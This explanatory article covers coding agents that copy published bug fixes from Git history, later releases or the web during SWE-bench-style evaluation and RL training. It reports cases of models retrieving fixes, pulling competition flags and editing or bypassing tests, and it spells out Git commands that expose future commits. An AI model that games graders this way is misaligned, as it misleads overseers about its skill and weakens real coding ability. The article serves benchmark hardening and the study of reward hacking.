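# Coding agents that copy the published fix from Git history or the web during reinforcement learning

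## Training a coding agent on bugs that have already been fixed

A coding agent is a large language model that completes programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code on a computer. AI companies and university groups train these agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times and a program grades each attempt. Training makes the model more likely to act as it did in the attempts that scored well. This requires many tasks that a program can grade. Public software projects are a source of such tasks because their developers report and fix bugs in the open. The record of a fixed bug includes a description of the fault, the faulty code and, often, tests that only the fixed code passes.

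The *reference fix* is the patch that human developers merged to fix the bug. It is public, and the agent can often access a copy while it works. An agent that submits the copy passes the same tests as an agent that understood the bug. *Solution retrieval* means obtaining the reference fix, or code that contains it, instead of working it out. It is one kind of *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward without doing the intended task.

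### From a pull request to a graded task

Much open-source software is on GitHub, a site that hosts projects and the discussion about them. Someone who finds a bug opens an *issue* describing it. A developer with a fix submits it as a *pull request*, a set of changes that the project's maintainers review and, if they accept it, merge.

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this record into a benchmark, and later training sets adapted their method. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept as candidates the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files.

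In an invented example, a date-handling library rejects 29 February, a user opens an issue, and a developer submits a pull request that changes `dates.py` and `tests/test_dates.py`. A script puts changes to files with "test" in their path into the test patch and the remaining changes into the reference fix. It also records the *base commit*, the state of the project just before the reference fix. The issue text becomes the task description, excluding comments written after the developer's first commit because they might reveal the solution.

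The builders then test each task by installing the project at the base commit, adding the test patch and running the tests, then adding the reference fix and running them again. They keep a task only if at least one test fails the first time and passes the second. In SWE-bench, 2,294 tasks passed this check.

The agent receives the issue and the code at the base commit. It does not receive the test patch, so the tests in that patch are *hidden tests*. When the agent finishes, the grader runs the hidden tests along with older tests that passed before and must still pass (a median of 51 per task in SWE-bench), and it gives no partial credit.

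The builders discard any task on which the reference fix fails, so the reference fix is the only patch certain to pass. A repair the agent writes itself may fail even if it is correct. *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen team, 2026) describes a task whose test requires a message containing the original developer's typing error, so a correct solution fails where a copied one passes. There is also usually little to copy, since the reference fixes in SWE-bench average 33 changed lines in fewer than two files.

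SWE-bench was mainly a way of measuring models. It was released with 19,000 further tasks for training, but without the means to run their tests, so these tasks could only be used to train models to imitate finished patches. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran SWE-bench's extraction script on other projects and built a *container* for each task so that the tests could be run. A container is a packaged, disposable system with the project and its dependencies installed, from which any number of attempts can start in the same state. Producing 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects took about 200 hours of human labour. Automation has since removed most of that labour. The Scale-SWE set in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) holds 100,000 tasks from 5,200 real projects, and the Qwen team describe an automated pipeline that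 follows the same steps and ends in a single script whose pass or fail result is the reward.

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) works the other way round. It starts from the latest working version of a project and breaks it, mostly by having a language model or a small program damage individual functions. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects. Only 2,344 undo a real pull request, and even those do so in the current code rather than at the base commit. An agent could find the answer to a SWE-smith task even if no later commit exists, because the correct code predates the bug and is still in the public project.

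### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the *harness*, makes it an agent. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes this process as a loop. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools, typically a command line and a file editor. If the model's response contains a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. Otherwise, the harness takes the response as the final answer and stops.

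*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), an early harness of this type, prompted the model for a thought and a command at each step. Using GPT-4 Turbo, it solved 12.5% of SWE-bench, compared with 3.8% for the best earlier system, which had no tools. The command line accounted for much of that gain, but it also made solution retrieval possible. In the original SWE-bench experiments, the model read the issue and a selection of files and wrote a patch in one go, without access to the rest of the project folder. An agent with a command line can search the folder, query the project's history and, if the container has a network connection, download web pages.

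A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task during training, and its *trajectory* is the ordered record of its reasoning, commands, outputs and edits. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several rollouts of the same task and the hidden tests grade each one. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in the passing rollouts more probable in similar situations and the actions in the failing ones less probable. The model learns little from a task that it always or never solves, because all the rollouts get the same grade, which is why Gui looked for tasks whose rewards varied between rollouts. The grade applies to the whole rollout, so if a rollout passes because of a copied patch, training also makes the commands that found the patch more probable.

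The SWE-Gym and SWE-smith papers instead used a simpler method, which is to keep the trajectories that passed the tests and train the model to imitate them. The tests still determine which trajectories the model learns from.

### What Git keeps after a checkout

Nearly all the relevant projects keep their history in Git, the version-control program that GitHub is built on. Git records history as a series of *commits*. Each commit is a snapshot of the whole project, with an author, a message and a pointer to the previous commit, called its parent. Git computes a commit's patch by comparing the commit's snapshot with its parent's.

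People find commits through *references*, which are names that point to a commit. A *branch* is a reference that moves forward as new commits are added. A *tag* normally stays on one commit, such as a release. A *remote* is a link to another copy of the project, such as the one on GitHub, and Git keeps remote-tracking branches that record where that copy's branches pointed when Git last contacted it. The *reflog* is a local record of where each reference used to point.

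A commit is *reachable* if a reference leads to it, directly or through a chain of parents. An unreachable commit is *dangling* if no other commit has it as a parent. As Gui explains, moving or deleting a reference changes which commits are reachable but doesn't delete any. Unreachable commits stay on disk until *garbage collection*, Git's clean-up routine, removes them.

Suppose the date library has four commits. A is the first version, B adds the date parser that rejects 29 February, C is the reference fix, and D prepares the next release. The base commit is B. C and D are *future commits*, which are commits made after the base commit. Someone building a training environment downloads the project and wants the agent to start from B.

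| What the builder does | What a plain `git log` lists | What still leads to C |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads ("clones") the project | A, B, C, D | The main branch |
| Checks out B | A, B | The main branch, the remote-tracking branch and the release tag, all of which `git log --all` follows |
| Deletes the branch, the remote and the tag | A, B | The reflog, which records that the working copy once stood at D |
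| Deletes the reflog | A, B | The stored commits themselves: the checking tool `git fsck` reports D as dangling, and D points to its parent, C |
| Runs garbage collection with immediate pruning | A, B | Nothing inside the repository |

From the second row on, the project looks as if the fix had never happened, but one or two commands can bring it back in every row except the last. Git's developers intended this ability to recover commits as protection against accidents. *Maintenance and Data Recovery*, a chapter of Git's official handbook, works through almost the same exercise, in which two commits disappear from the log and are recovered through the reflog, then recovered again with `git fsck` after the reflog is gone.

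Waiting for Git to delete old objects does not help much either. According to Git's documentation, reflog entries last 90 days by default, or 30 days if they do not belong to the current branch, and the clean-up command gives unreachable objects a two-week grace period. Automatic clean-up runs only when there are around 7,000 or more loose objects or more than 50 packfiles, so a freshly built container will normally still hold everything that came with the download.

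Git doesn't copy unreachable commits when it fetches from another repository, as the programmer Klabnik points out in *git history modification and libuv*. A builder who resets a project, strips its references and then makes a fresh clone over the network therefore gets a cleaner copy than one who duplicates the folder. For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues mirrored the original repositories, with every commit, branch and tag, on the day they collected the tasks, so the mirrors included the fixes. They made the mirrors because a project might later rewrite its history and remove a base commit, which would make the task unusable. They took care to keep the solution out of the issue text, but in 2023 no model in their experiments could run a Git command to find it in the history.

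### Other places where the fix survives

An agent can still copy the fix from the online repository after its local Git history has been cleaned. This is the most convenient route, because GitHub serves any pull request as a web page and as a plain patch file, and the issue thread usually links to the pull request. Removing the agent's web browser does not block this route if the agent can still download files from the command line.

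Newer releases of the software also include the fix. A Python package normally contains its own source code, so an agent can download a version released after the fix and read `dates.py` there, without visiting the project's page. Sometimes the container already has a later version of the library installed as a dependency of something else, so the agent doesn't need to download it.

Building the environment can also leave behind files that reveal the fix. A clone records where it came from, and if that was a temporary folder that nobody deleted, the complete original repository may still be on the disk. Compiled files and package caches can contain code from after the base commit even where the visible source is old. Gui saw agents search for such leftovers, including test suites in temporary storage, package caches and second copies of the source.

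The last place an agent can find the fix is the model's own memory. Language models learn from large amounts of public code, which may include fixes published before the training data was collected. Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing models' results on pull requests from before and after 2023. Most models did about equally well on both. GPT-4 solved 1.96% of the older tasks and none of the newer ones, but it was tested on only a quarter of the tasks, so the difference amounts to a handful of solutions. The models of 2023 were also so weak at this work that the comparison is little evidence about later ones. No change to the container can remove what a model remembers, and researchers disagree on whether using it is cheating. Gui considers recall legitimate, while *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) lists training memory as a shortcut alongside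 Git history and upstream code.

### Retrieval, tampering and ordinary reading

An agent can also pass through *verifier tampering*, which means changing or bypassing the tests or the program that runs them. The Qwen team's examples include weakening a test's assertion, marking a test to be skipped, and editing a configuration file so that tests the agent would fail never run. Hidden tests make tampering harder because the agent cannot edit a file it does not have, but it may still be able to change the settings under which those tests run.

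Tampering leaves the bug in place, so anyone who tries the program on 29 February will notice it, whereas solution retrieval fixes the date parser with a patch the maintainers have already accepted. Stricter tests therefore won't expose the copying, and neither will a careful review of the final code unless the reviewer recognises the patch. The evidence is in the commands the agent ran before the edit, which are recorded in the trajectory, and a grader that checks only the finished code will miss it.

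Reading a project's past commits is different, and programmers do it all the time. The message on commit B may explain why the parser treats February as it does, or an older commit may show how the maintainers handled a similar complaint. The person who wrote the reference fix had access to all of this. Gui therefore draws the line at the base commit and counts it as reward hacking when the agent reaches information from after that point, or information that encodes the answer.

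The distinction is less clear in practice, because the same command can fall on either side of it. `git log --all` lists commits from every branch, including future ones. Gui still counts it as honest work, because engineers run it routinely and future commits are not its direct target. The Qwen team list even a plain `git log` among the signs of what they call repository-history mining, where the agent uses local history to reconstruct a future fix. Both positions depend on the agent's intent, which an auditor has to infer from the trajectory, so two audits of the same rollouts can produce different counts. The definition of solution retrieval gives a somewhat firmer test, which is whether the agent obtained the fix. An agent that lists all commits, sees the title of C and goes back to the parser has not obtained it, though the title may have helped. If the agent then runs `git show` on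 C, it has obtained the fix, because that command prints the patch.

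## 2025: agents find the fix in the repository's own history

By 2025 the usual test of a coding agent was *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers had checked and judged solvable. Agents worked on these tasks with a command line, in containers that held the project and its Git history. The benchmark's maintainers had written code that moved the project back to the base commit and removed the remote. They believed this was enough to hide everything after the base commit, but the later commits were still on the disk.

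### A warning in a post about disk space

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on new models, described the problem in July 2025 in a post mostly about shrinking the container images for the full SWE-bench. An *image* is the stored template from which a container starts. The original images took a long time to build and filled 684 GiB, and Epoch AI's only evaluations engineer had rebuilt them to fit into 67 GiB. The post explains how, and includes a walkthrough of the set-up script for one task, fixing a bug in the web framework Django.

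The script clones Django from GitHub with its whole history. It runs `git reset --hard`, which returns the main branch and the files to the base commit, and `git remote remove origin`, which deletes the link to GitHub and its remote-tracking branches. It then installs the project. Git history made up 291 MB of the 330 MB that these steps added to the image.

Neither Git command removes tags, so if a project tags its releases, an agent can check out a later release by name and read the fixed file. The engineer identified this route and a second one, recovering dangling commits with `git fsck --lost-found`. Deleting the entire history would have blocked both, but the engineer thought an agent should be able to read a project's past, as a human developer can, and that only future commits should be removed.

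At that point the engineer had not seen a model do this. The post describes it as something a "sophisticated cheating model" could do in theory, and says it was unlikely to matter with current models but might become a problem with later ones. Epoch AI left the future commits in its own images because it wanted the images to be identical to those the original scripts produced.

### The pytest case

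In early September 2025 Jacob Kahn, a manager at the Meta AI research laboratory FAIR, opened issue 465 on SWE-bench's GitHub page, titled "Repo State Loopholes During Agentic Evaluation". The general press covered his post within days. According to The Star's *Popular AI model performance benchmark may be flawed, Meta researchers warn* (2025), he wrote that his group had identified "multiple loopholes" in SWE-bench Verified.

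In one documented run, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet worked on pytest-dev__pytest-6202, a task involving the Python testing tool pytest. The agent ran `git log --all` and filtered the output for words from the issue. The results included the commits with the fix. It then wrote that the bug was real, that later versions of pytest had already fixed it, and that the container's version, 5.2.4, needed the same fix, which it applied.

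If the container came from a script like the one for Django, the agent probably found the fix through the tags. The reset had moved the main branch and the other command had deleted the remote-tracking branches, so `--all` had little else to follow. The agent didn't need to recover dangling commits or do anything else an ordinary programmer would find unusual.

Gui would not object to `git log --all` on its own, but the agent also searched the output for this particular bug, found the repair and used it, which is a clear case of solution retrieval. It is much less clear whether the agent was trying to cheat. Maintainers often backport fixes, carrying them from a newer version to an older one, and a container that holds pytest 5.2.4 alongside commits from later releases looks very much like a setup for backporting. The agent's stated reason fits that explanation. The score is still invalid,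 because the task was supposed to measure whether the agent could work out the repair.

### The repair, and the benchmark it missed

The SWE-bench team described the leak as an ordinary bug in code they had thought good enough, and began releasing new images in which agents could not reach the future commits. They also started work on a website where anyone could browse and search the trajectories that agent developers had submitted. Until then people had to download them in bulk, which may partly explain why the behaviour had gone unnoticed.

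The repair removed future commits only from Python projects. For other languages, the team's code for building the images still only removed the remote. SWE-bench Multilingual extends the benchmark with 300 tasks in those other languages. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing harnesses, reports that a manual inspection of its containers found the reference fixes still in the history. Some task descriptions mentioned the pull request number, so an agent could search the history for it and print the patch.

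The Claw-SWE-Bench team then removed the future commits and reran eight models on the same tasks with the same harness. None scored higher. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points (24 of the 300 tasks), Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0, and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Scores vary somewhat between runs, so a two-point drop may well be chance. But the largest drop is too big to dismiss as chance, which would probably also have raised a few of the eight scores.

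SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark in the family, had the same leak as SWE-bench Multilingual. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the coding-model company Poolside reports encountering it.

Epoch AI went further than the original repair in its own evaluations. It removes all Git history after the date of the original issue and blocks network access, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, its description of how it runs the benchmark.

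### How far the old scores were in doubt

Kahn's post raised the question of whether the bug had affected results that companies had already published. A member of the SWE-bench team replied to critics that it had affected a tiny fraction of the agents, in a tiny fraction of their runs, and that it did not change the overall picture. This was more confident than the evidence allowed, because in the issue thread the team described its search as quick and preliminary and acknowledged that it had no way to check the existing trajectories automatically. The claim may have been right, but it was an estimate made without a count of the affected runs.

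Counting retrievals would not have directly measured the error in the scores, because an agent that copies a fix might have solved the task without it. A complete count therefore gives only an upper limit on the inflation, and a quick search can't give even that because it misses cases. The before-and-after comparison in *Claw-SWE-Bench* avoids both problems by measuring the change in the score itself, but it covers different models and tasks from those in the 2025 results.

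The old scores were also suspect because models may have recalled answers from training. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) found in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* that two Claude models named the files to edit far more often on this benchmark than on similar ones.

The best independent check on the maintainers' estimate is *Cheating in AI agent evaluations*, published at the end of November 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST. CAISI searched logs it had collected earlier for other purposes, using a tool it built in which a language model flags suspicious transcripts. People then reviewed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. CAISI warns that its figures leave out any cheating the tool missed.

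On SWE-bench Verified, the logs covered 498 tasks, with one attempt per task by each of five models: OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, Anthropic's Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1-0528. CAISI knew of the reports about Git history and looked for the same behaviour. Opus 4 viewed future commits in some runs, but never the reference fix for its own task. In one example, it searched the Git log for a number that appeared in the tests for its issue and found a later commit that changed related tests. Later tests can reveal what the hidden tests check. This does not count as solution retrieval, but Gui would still consider it reward hacking if the agent was deliberately looking for later commits.

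The successful retrievals in CAISI's logs used the internet instead. CAISI had left the network open so that agents could install the packages a task required. In two of its 498 tasks, o3 used this access to read a newer version of the code it was supposed to repair, then based its solution on that version. For example, it downloaded the current file from GitHub, and it installed the latest release with Python's package manager and read the source. CAISI found no successful cases among the other four models.

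The cases CAISI found could have raised o3's score by at most two tasks in 498, or 0.4 percentage points. This supports the maintainers' view that the effect on scores was small for models of mid-2025, but it doesn't justify much confidence about later models. Opus 4.7's loss of eight points on the multilingual tasks is about twenty times as large, though the comparison is rough because the harness was different and pull request numbers in the task descriptions made the fix easier to find.

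### Leaked answers outside SWE-bench

CAISI found the same behaviour on *Cybench*, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions in which the agent must break into a system or examine files to find a secret string, called a flag. Competitors often publish their solutions afterwards. GPT-5 solved three puzzles by finding a flag or a walkthrough online, and o3 solved one. In a transcript CAISI reproduces, GPT-5 downloaded walkthroughs from the command line, searched them for the letters the flag had to begin with, and submitted the match. CAISI also discovered that it had left a flag in a configuration file that agents could open, and that agents had found it.

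CAISI groups all this under "solution contamination", meaning that an agent solves a task with information that it was not meant to have and would not have in the realistic setting that the test imitates. This standard differs slightly from Gui's line at the base commit, because CAISI asks whether someone doing the real job could have had the information. The two standards give the same result in the pytest case only if the job is to fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet. A programmer who maintains an old release would have access to the later fix, and it would be sensible to use it.

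Attempts to cheat were far more common than successes. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited test files at least once, o4-mini most often, but the grader restored those files before running them. o3 also tried, without success, to make the tests import a newer installed version of the project instead of the code it was supposed to repair, for example by adding a file that changes how Python starts up. This is closer to solution retrieval, because the tests would have passed on the maintainers' fix even though o3 had not copied any of it. CAISI caught o3 looking up the newer code on two tasks, but recorded five that o4-mini passed by removing checks or adding special cases for the tests. On this evidence, solution retrieval was not yet the main way agents obtained undeserved passes.

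METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, described the wider problem in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025, before either the Epoch AI post or Kahn's issue. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites METR for the observation that reward hacking became increasingly evident in early and mid 2025. That observation is about reward hacking in general and includes no rate for copied fixes.

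### Why the models did it

The SWE-bench and CAISI cases all occurred during evaluations, when a model's weights stay fixed. A copied fix can therefore raise a score, but the model doesn't learn from it. Some models in the logs looked for an existing answer and used it, but it was impossible to tell from the logs where that tendency came from.

One member of the SWE-bench team suggested that the leak went unnoticed for so long because only recent models exploited it, perhaps because of reward hacking during training. This could plausibly have happened if the builders of training sets copied SWE-bench's containers as well as its method of making tasks. A model in training would then have had access to the same future commits and earned reward for using them. CAISI mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had both described agents in training that made tests pass without doing the work, but the methods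 it lists are hard-coding the expected values and bypassing the tests, not copying a correct fix.

Other explanations fit the same logs about equally well. Programmers routinely check whether someone has already fixed a bug, and a model that has learned from their work could pick up the practice without being rewarded for it. Newer models are also better at using a command line. CAISI notes that the two models that found Cybench answers online were among the more recent and capable ones it tested, and that GPT-5 succeeded more often than its predecessor, o3. On SWE-bench Verified, however, o3 had two cases and GPT-5 had none, and both comparisons rest on too few cases to be strong evidence.

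Separating these explanations would require tracking whether a single model copied more often as reinforcement learning progressed. Kahn's examples and CAISI's logs can't show this because they cover only the behavior of finished models.

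## January 2026: reinforcement learning rewards the copying

In January 2026 the electronics company Xiaomi published the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, which is mainly about its own language model. An appendix describes a small experiment with a different model, Qwen3-32B. Xiaomi's team trained Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning in containers that still held the future commits. As training went on, the model increasingly used commands that search a project's history.

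This is expected, given how training programs use test results to change a model. The same calculation shows that the harm goes well beyond an inflated score.

### Credit for the search

Even when a copied patch is good code, rewarding it credits the wrong actions. As Gui notes, training reinforces a shortcut that satisfies the reward just as it would reinforce a real solution.

In the date library example, an agent that copies reads the issue, searches the history for "29 February", prints commit C and types the same lines into `dates.py`. With the patch already in its conversation, the model is almost certain to reproduce it correctly, so training changes little at that step. Training has much more effect on the decision to search the history, because the model could easily have done something else. In an honest rollout, the uncertain steps are choosing which file to open, finding the cause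 of the failure and working out how to repair it, and these are the steps a coding agent needs to get better at.

For the same reason, a model learns less from copying a fix than it would from the same fix as ordinary training text. When it trains to imitate finished patches, it has to predict the repair from the issue and the faulty code, without having just read the answer.

How far a rollout moves the model depends on its *advantage*, a number for how much better it did than the other attempts at the same task. A common training method for language models is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the group is a set of rollouts of one task. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) gives its formula:

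advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes all the actions in a rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The table shows the advantages for three groups of eight rollouts, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The standard deviation is calculated by dividing by the number of rollouts, as in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026).

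| Group of eight rollouts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 honest pass, 3 copied passes, 4 honest failures | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 copied passes, 6 honest failures | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 copied pass, 7 honest failures | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

In the first group, the four passes each get +1, so three quarters of the positive reinforcement goes to copying. Honest work gets +1 for its one pass and a total of −4 for its four failures, so on balance training moves the model away from honest work.

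In the second group, no honest attempt passes. Each rollout that copies the fix gets an advantage of +1.73, and each honest attempt gets −0.58. Some honest attempts may have come close, with the right file and the right diagnosis but one missed edge case. Training still makes all their steps less probable, because the advantage applies to the whole rollout. If no rollout had copied the fix, all eight would have failed, every advantage would have been zero, and the task would not have changed the model.

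The third group shows what can happen when a model first tries copying. Rarer successes get larger advantages, so if one attempt passes by copying and the other seven fail, the passing attempt gets +2.65.

Some teams use a different formula. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an open project to train a coding agent, leaves out the standard deviation and compares each reward with the average of the other rollouts in the group. In the second group, a copied pass then gets +0.86 and an honest failure gets −0.29. The numbers are smaller, but a copied pass still gains three times as much as an honest failure loses.

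### When copying spreads

A small model shows when training makes copying more common. It is an illustration and does not describe any actual run. Suppose the agent decides at the start of each rollout whether to copy or to work honestly. Let *a* be the share of rollouts that copy, *c* the pass rate when copying and *h* the pass rate when working honestly. The expected reward is

*ac* + (1 − *a*)*h*

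Training changes *a* by adjusting the model's preference for copying, which is easiest to measure in log-odds, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). A small increase in the log-odds raises *a* by *a*(1 − *a*) times that amount, and each unit of *a* changes the expected reward by *c* − *h*. The gradient, which is how fast the reward rises with the log-odds, is the product of the two:

*a*(1 − *a*)(*c* − *h*)

The term *a*(1 − *a*) is positive unless *a* is exactly 0 or 1, so whether copying grows or shrinks depends only on the sign of *c* − *h*. Copying grows whenever it passes more often than honest work, even if honest work passes most of the time.

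The gap between *c* and *h* is widest on hard tasks. Searching a history is about as easy for a subtle bug as for a trivial one, so *c* stays roughly constant while *h* falls. If *c* is 0.95, the gap is 0.05 on a task that honest work solves 90% of the time and 0.85 on one that it solves 10% of the time. The pressure to copy is therefore 17 times stronger on the harder task, even though the model has more left to learn there. The habit of searching may also spread to easy tasks, because the same weights handle every task.

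How fast copying spreads depends on the term *a*(1 − *a*), which is largest when half the rollouts copy and close to zero when almost none or almost all do. Copying therefore spreads slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off near 100%. If *a* is exactly zero, the gradient is also zero, because a model that never copies is never rewarded for it. In practice, models do try copying. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, reports that before its developers added defences, agents read the Git history in 4.6 to 20.5% of cases and downloaded the reference fix in 1.9%. Some agents may have read the history for legitimate reasons, but the downloads alone are enough for copying to start growing.

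Other parts of the reward can widen the gap between *c* and *h*. In SWE-Master, a correct patch earns half the reward if the rollout ran out of time, turns or text before the agent submitted it. Song and colleagues introduced this rule because about 20% of rollouts early in training never reached a submission, and roughly a quarter of those had solved the task. But a long investigation is more likely to hit a limit than a quick search through the history, so the rule favours copying where it is possible. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a later model, describes a similar deduction for successful rollouts that are longer than others in their group. Xiaomi combines it with a check that cancels the reward for confirmed copies.

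*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tested a different kind of faulty reward, and its results fit the small model well. In its short GRPO runs, of 320 responses each, the grading program accepted some wrong answers. On average over five runs, the share of responses accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. By the end, about 98% of the accepted answers were wrong. All five runs changed in the same direction, as did runs from a second starting model.

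The comparison is inexact because a copied patch is correct. In a coding run, the loss in performance would not show up on the training tasks, only on tasks with no answer to copy.

### What the run fails to learn

In the small model, honest skill affects the expected reward only in rollouts that do not copy, so an improvement in *h* raises the reward by only (1 − *a*) times as much. The reward rises by half the improvement when half the rollouts copy, and by a hundredth of it when 99% do. In the latter case, the agent can keep getting a high reward while learning almost nothing about repairing code.

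An agent that searches for a published fix will find nothing if nobody has fixed the bug. It then has to write the fix itself, a skill that training has barely improved and may have damaged by penalising honest attempts that failed. This is a serious problem because new bugs are a large part of what people want coding agents for. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a training system from the data company Snowflake and its university partners. They argue that a tighter harness can correct an inflated benchmark score, but a model that has learned to retrieve fixes has to be trained again.

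Copying also makes unsolvable tasks look learnable. Many training programs, including the one in *MiMo-V2.6*, drop any group whose rollouts all get the same reward. This filter correctly removes a task that the model fails on every attempt. But if two of those attempts pass by copying the fix, the task stays in training, and all the model can learn from it is to copy.

Some tasks are nearly unsolvable because their tests require behaviour not described in the issue. Liu and colleagues used a language-model agent to audit 17,861 training tasks and found 1,233 with this flaw. An agent working from the issue can pass these only by guessing what the original developer did. The reference fix always passes, so the gap between *c* and *h* is about as wide as it can be.

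Copying can also distort task selection, because teams that choose tasks by difficulty usually measure it by pass rate. For SWE-Master, Song and colleagues ran between three and twelve attempts at each task and kept only the tasks with both passes and failures. A model trained without this filter solved 54.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 57.8% for one trained with it. If agents copy the published fix during those attempts, an impossible task can look moderately hard and stay in the set, and a moderately hard task can look trivial and be dropped.

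The second error can also happen during training. Arctic-SWE treats a task as mastered and permanently retires it once all eight rollouts in a single group solve it. A model that solves a task without copying half the time has about one chance in 250 of passing all eight. If it copies instead, and copying works 95% of the time, the chance is about two in three. The rule would then retire the task before the model had learned to solve it. Liu and colleagues cleaned the containers for their main runs, so this is a weakness of the rule, not something they observed. But in one run the rule had retired 48% of the tasks by step 450, and the team's adjusted measure of training reward counts every retired task as a success from then on.

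### History searches during training

Xiaomi trained the code skills of MiMo-V2-Flash on about 90,000 tasks from real GitHub issues and 30,000 synthetic ones. The agent had a command line, an editing tool and a tool for finishing the task. The developers kept the instructions minimal and prescribed no workflow, so that the model could "discover best practices during training". An agent with that much freedom can also find the published fix in the Git history.

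The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes the same bug in the official SWE-bench images that Kahn had reported. To see how the bug would affect training, the team ran reinforcement learning on Qwen3-32B in unprocessed images and counted keywords such as `git log --all` in its trajectories. The count grew, which the report treats as a sign of reward hacking.

The experiment follows a single model, so differences between models cannot explain the rise, whereas they could explain the results of CAISI's comparison of o3 and GPT-5. The rise is also evidence against the idea that models merely picked up the habit from human programmers. Imitation could explain why a model searches the history at the start of training, but not why it searches more as training continues.

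A keyword count is still a rough measure. It shows that the agent issued a command, but not whether the output contained the fix or whether the agent used it. The count can also rise just because rollouts get longer and include more commands of every kind. SWE-Master's agent took more turns as its reinforcement learning progressed, even though its harness blocked history searches.

Because the count relies on a search for Git keywords, it also misses copying that involves no Git command. In one example from *MiMo-V2.6*, an agent that had to repair an import bug in pytest used Python's package manager to install pytest 5.4.3, then read the fixed source in the installed package.

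A second run of the same model in cleaned containers would have been the most useful addition. Searches in those containers find no future commits, so if the count had risen just as fast, the reward for copying could not have been the cause. The Qwen team later published a related comparison of training with and without monitoring.

Xiaomi switched to the newest SWE-bench images for evaluation and cleaned its own training images in the same way. The team reports that it repeatedly confirmed that its model showed no reward hacking, but if it checked by searching for the same keywords, it would miss the same cases.

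Liu and colleagues published stronger evidence in October 2026, from training a 9-billion-parameter model. The containers held complete copies of the projects, with the main branch typically thousands of commits ahead of the base commit. Instead of counting keywords, the team measured the share of rollouts in which a Git command reached beyond the base commit. That share rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200.

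The team also estimated that these commands added 0.30 to mean reward, where a pass earns 1, and that a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. In the small model's terms, *c* exceeded *h* by roughly 0.3, and copying spread to almost every rollout. The estimate could be too high, because rollouts from late in the run searched more and may also have passed more often for other reasons. A command that reaches past the base commit also doesn't necessarily print the fix. But longer rollouts don't convincingly explain a rise to 99%, and the link with reward makes it much less likely that the searches were harmless curiosity.

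### A model trained with the commands blocked

Song and colleagues saw their agent use `git log` and `git show` to look for reference fixes, and they cite Xiaomi's report as finding the same behavior. One of their data sources was SWE-Gym. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), a later report that examined many training environments for leaked answers, SWE-Gym's containers held the full Git history, so an agent could find the fix with `git log --all`.

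To prevent the copying, the team blocked both commands but left the history in place. When the agent tries either command, the harness does not run it and returns an instruction to use a different command or tool. The team applied the block both when collecting trajectories for the model to imitate and later during reinforcement learning.

Blocking two named commands leaves other routes open, such as checking out a later release by its tag. The team also kept the network connection for installing packages, so an agent could still download a newer release.

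The team tested the effect of the block by evaluating the trained models on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, first with the commands blocked and then with them allowed. They also identified the attempts in which the agent used Git to look for the answer.

| Model | Solved, commands blocked | Solved, commands allowed | Attempts that searched for the fix | Share of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
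| After imitation training | 57.8% | 57.0% | 51 | 56.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 61.4% | 58.4% | 28 | 57.1% |

Both scores went down slightly when the models had access to the history. Song and colleagues think the models were bad at exploiting it because they had never been able to do so in training, so their attempts succeeded less often than ordinary problem-solving would have.

The team's numbers do not support the second half of this explanation well. The percentages suggest one attempt per task, in which case the model after reinforcement learning solved 307 tasks with the commands blocked and 292 with them allowed. With the commands allowed, it passed 16 of the 28 attempts in which it searched for the fix (57.1%) and 276 of the other 472 (58.5%), about the same rate. Even if all 28 searches had ended in a pass, the total would have been 304, short of 307, so bad searches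 cannot account for the whole drop and probably account for very little of it.

Chance could account for most of the drop. For two independent runs of 500 tasks at these pass rates, the standard error of the difference is about three percentage points, as large as the drop. Using the same tasks in both runs makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but one pair of runs is not enough to establish a three-point effect. The 0.8-point drop after imitation training amounts to only four tasks.

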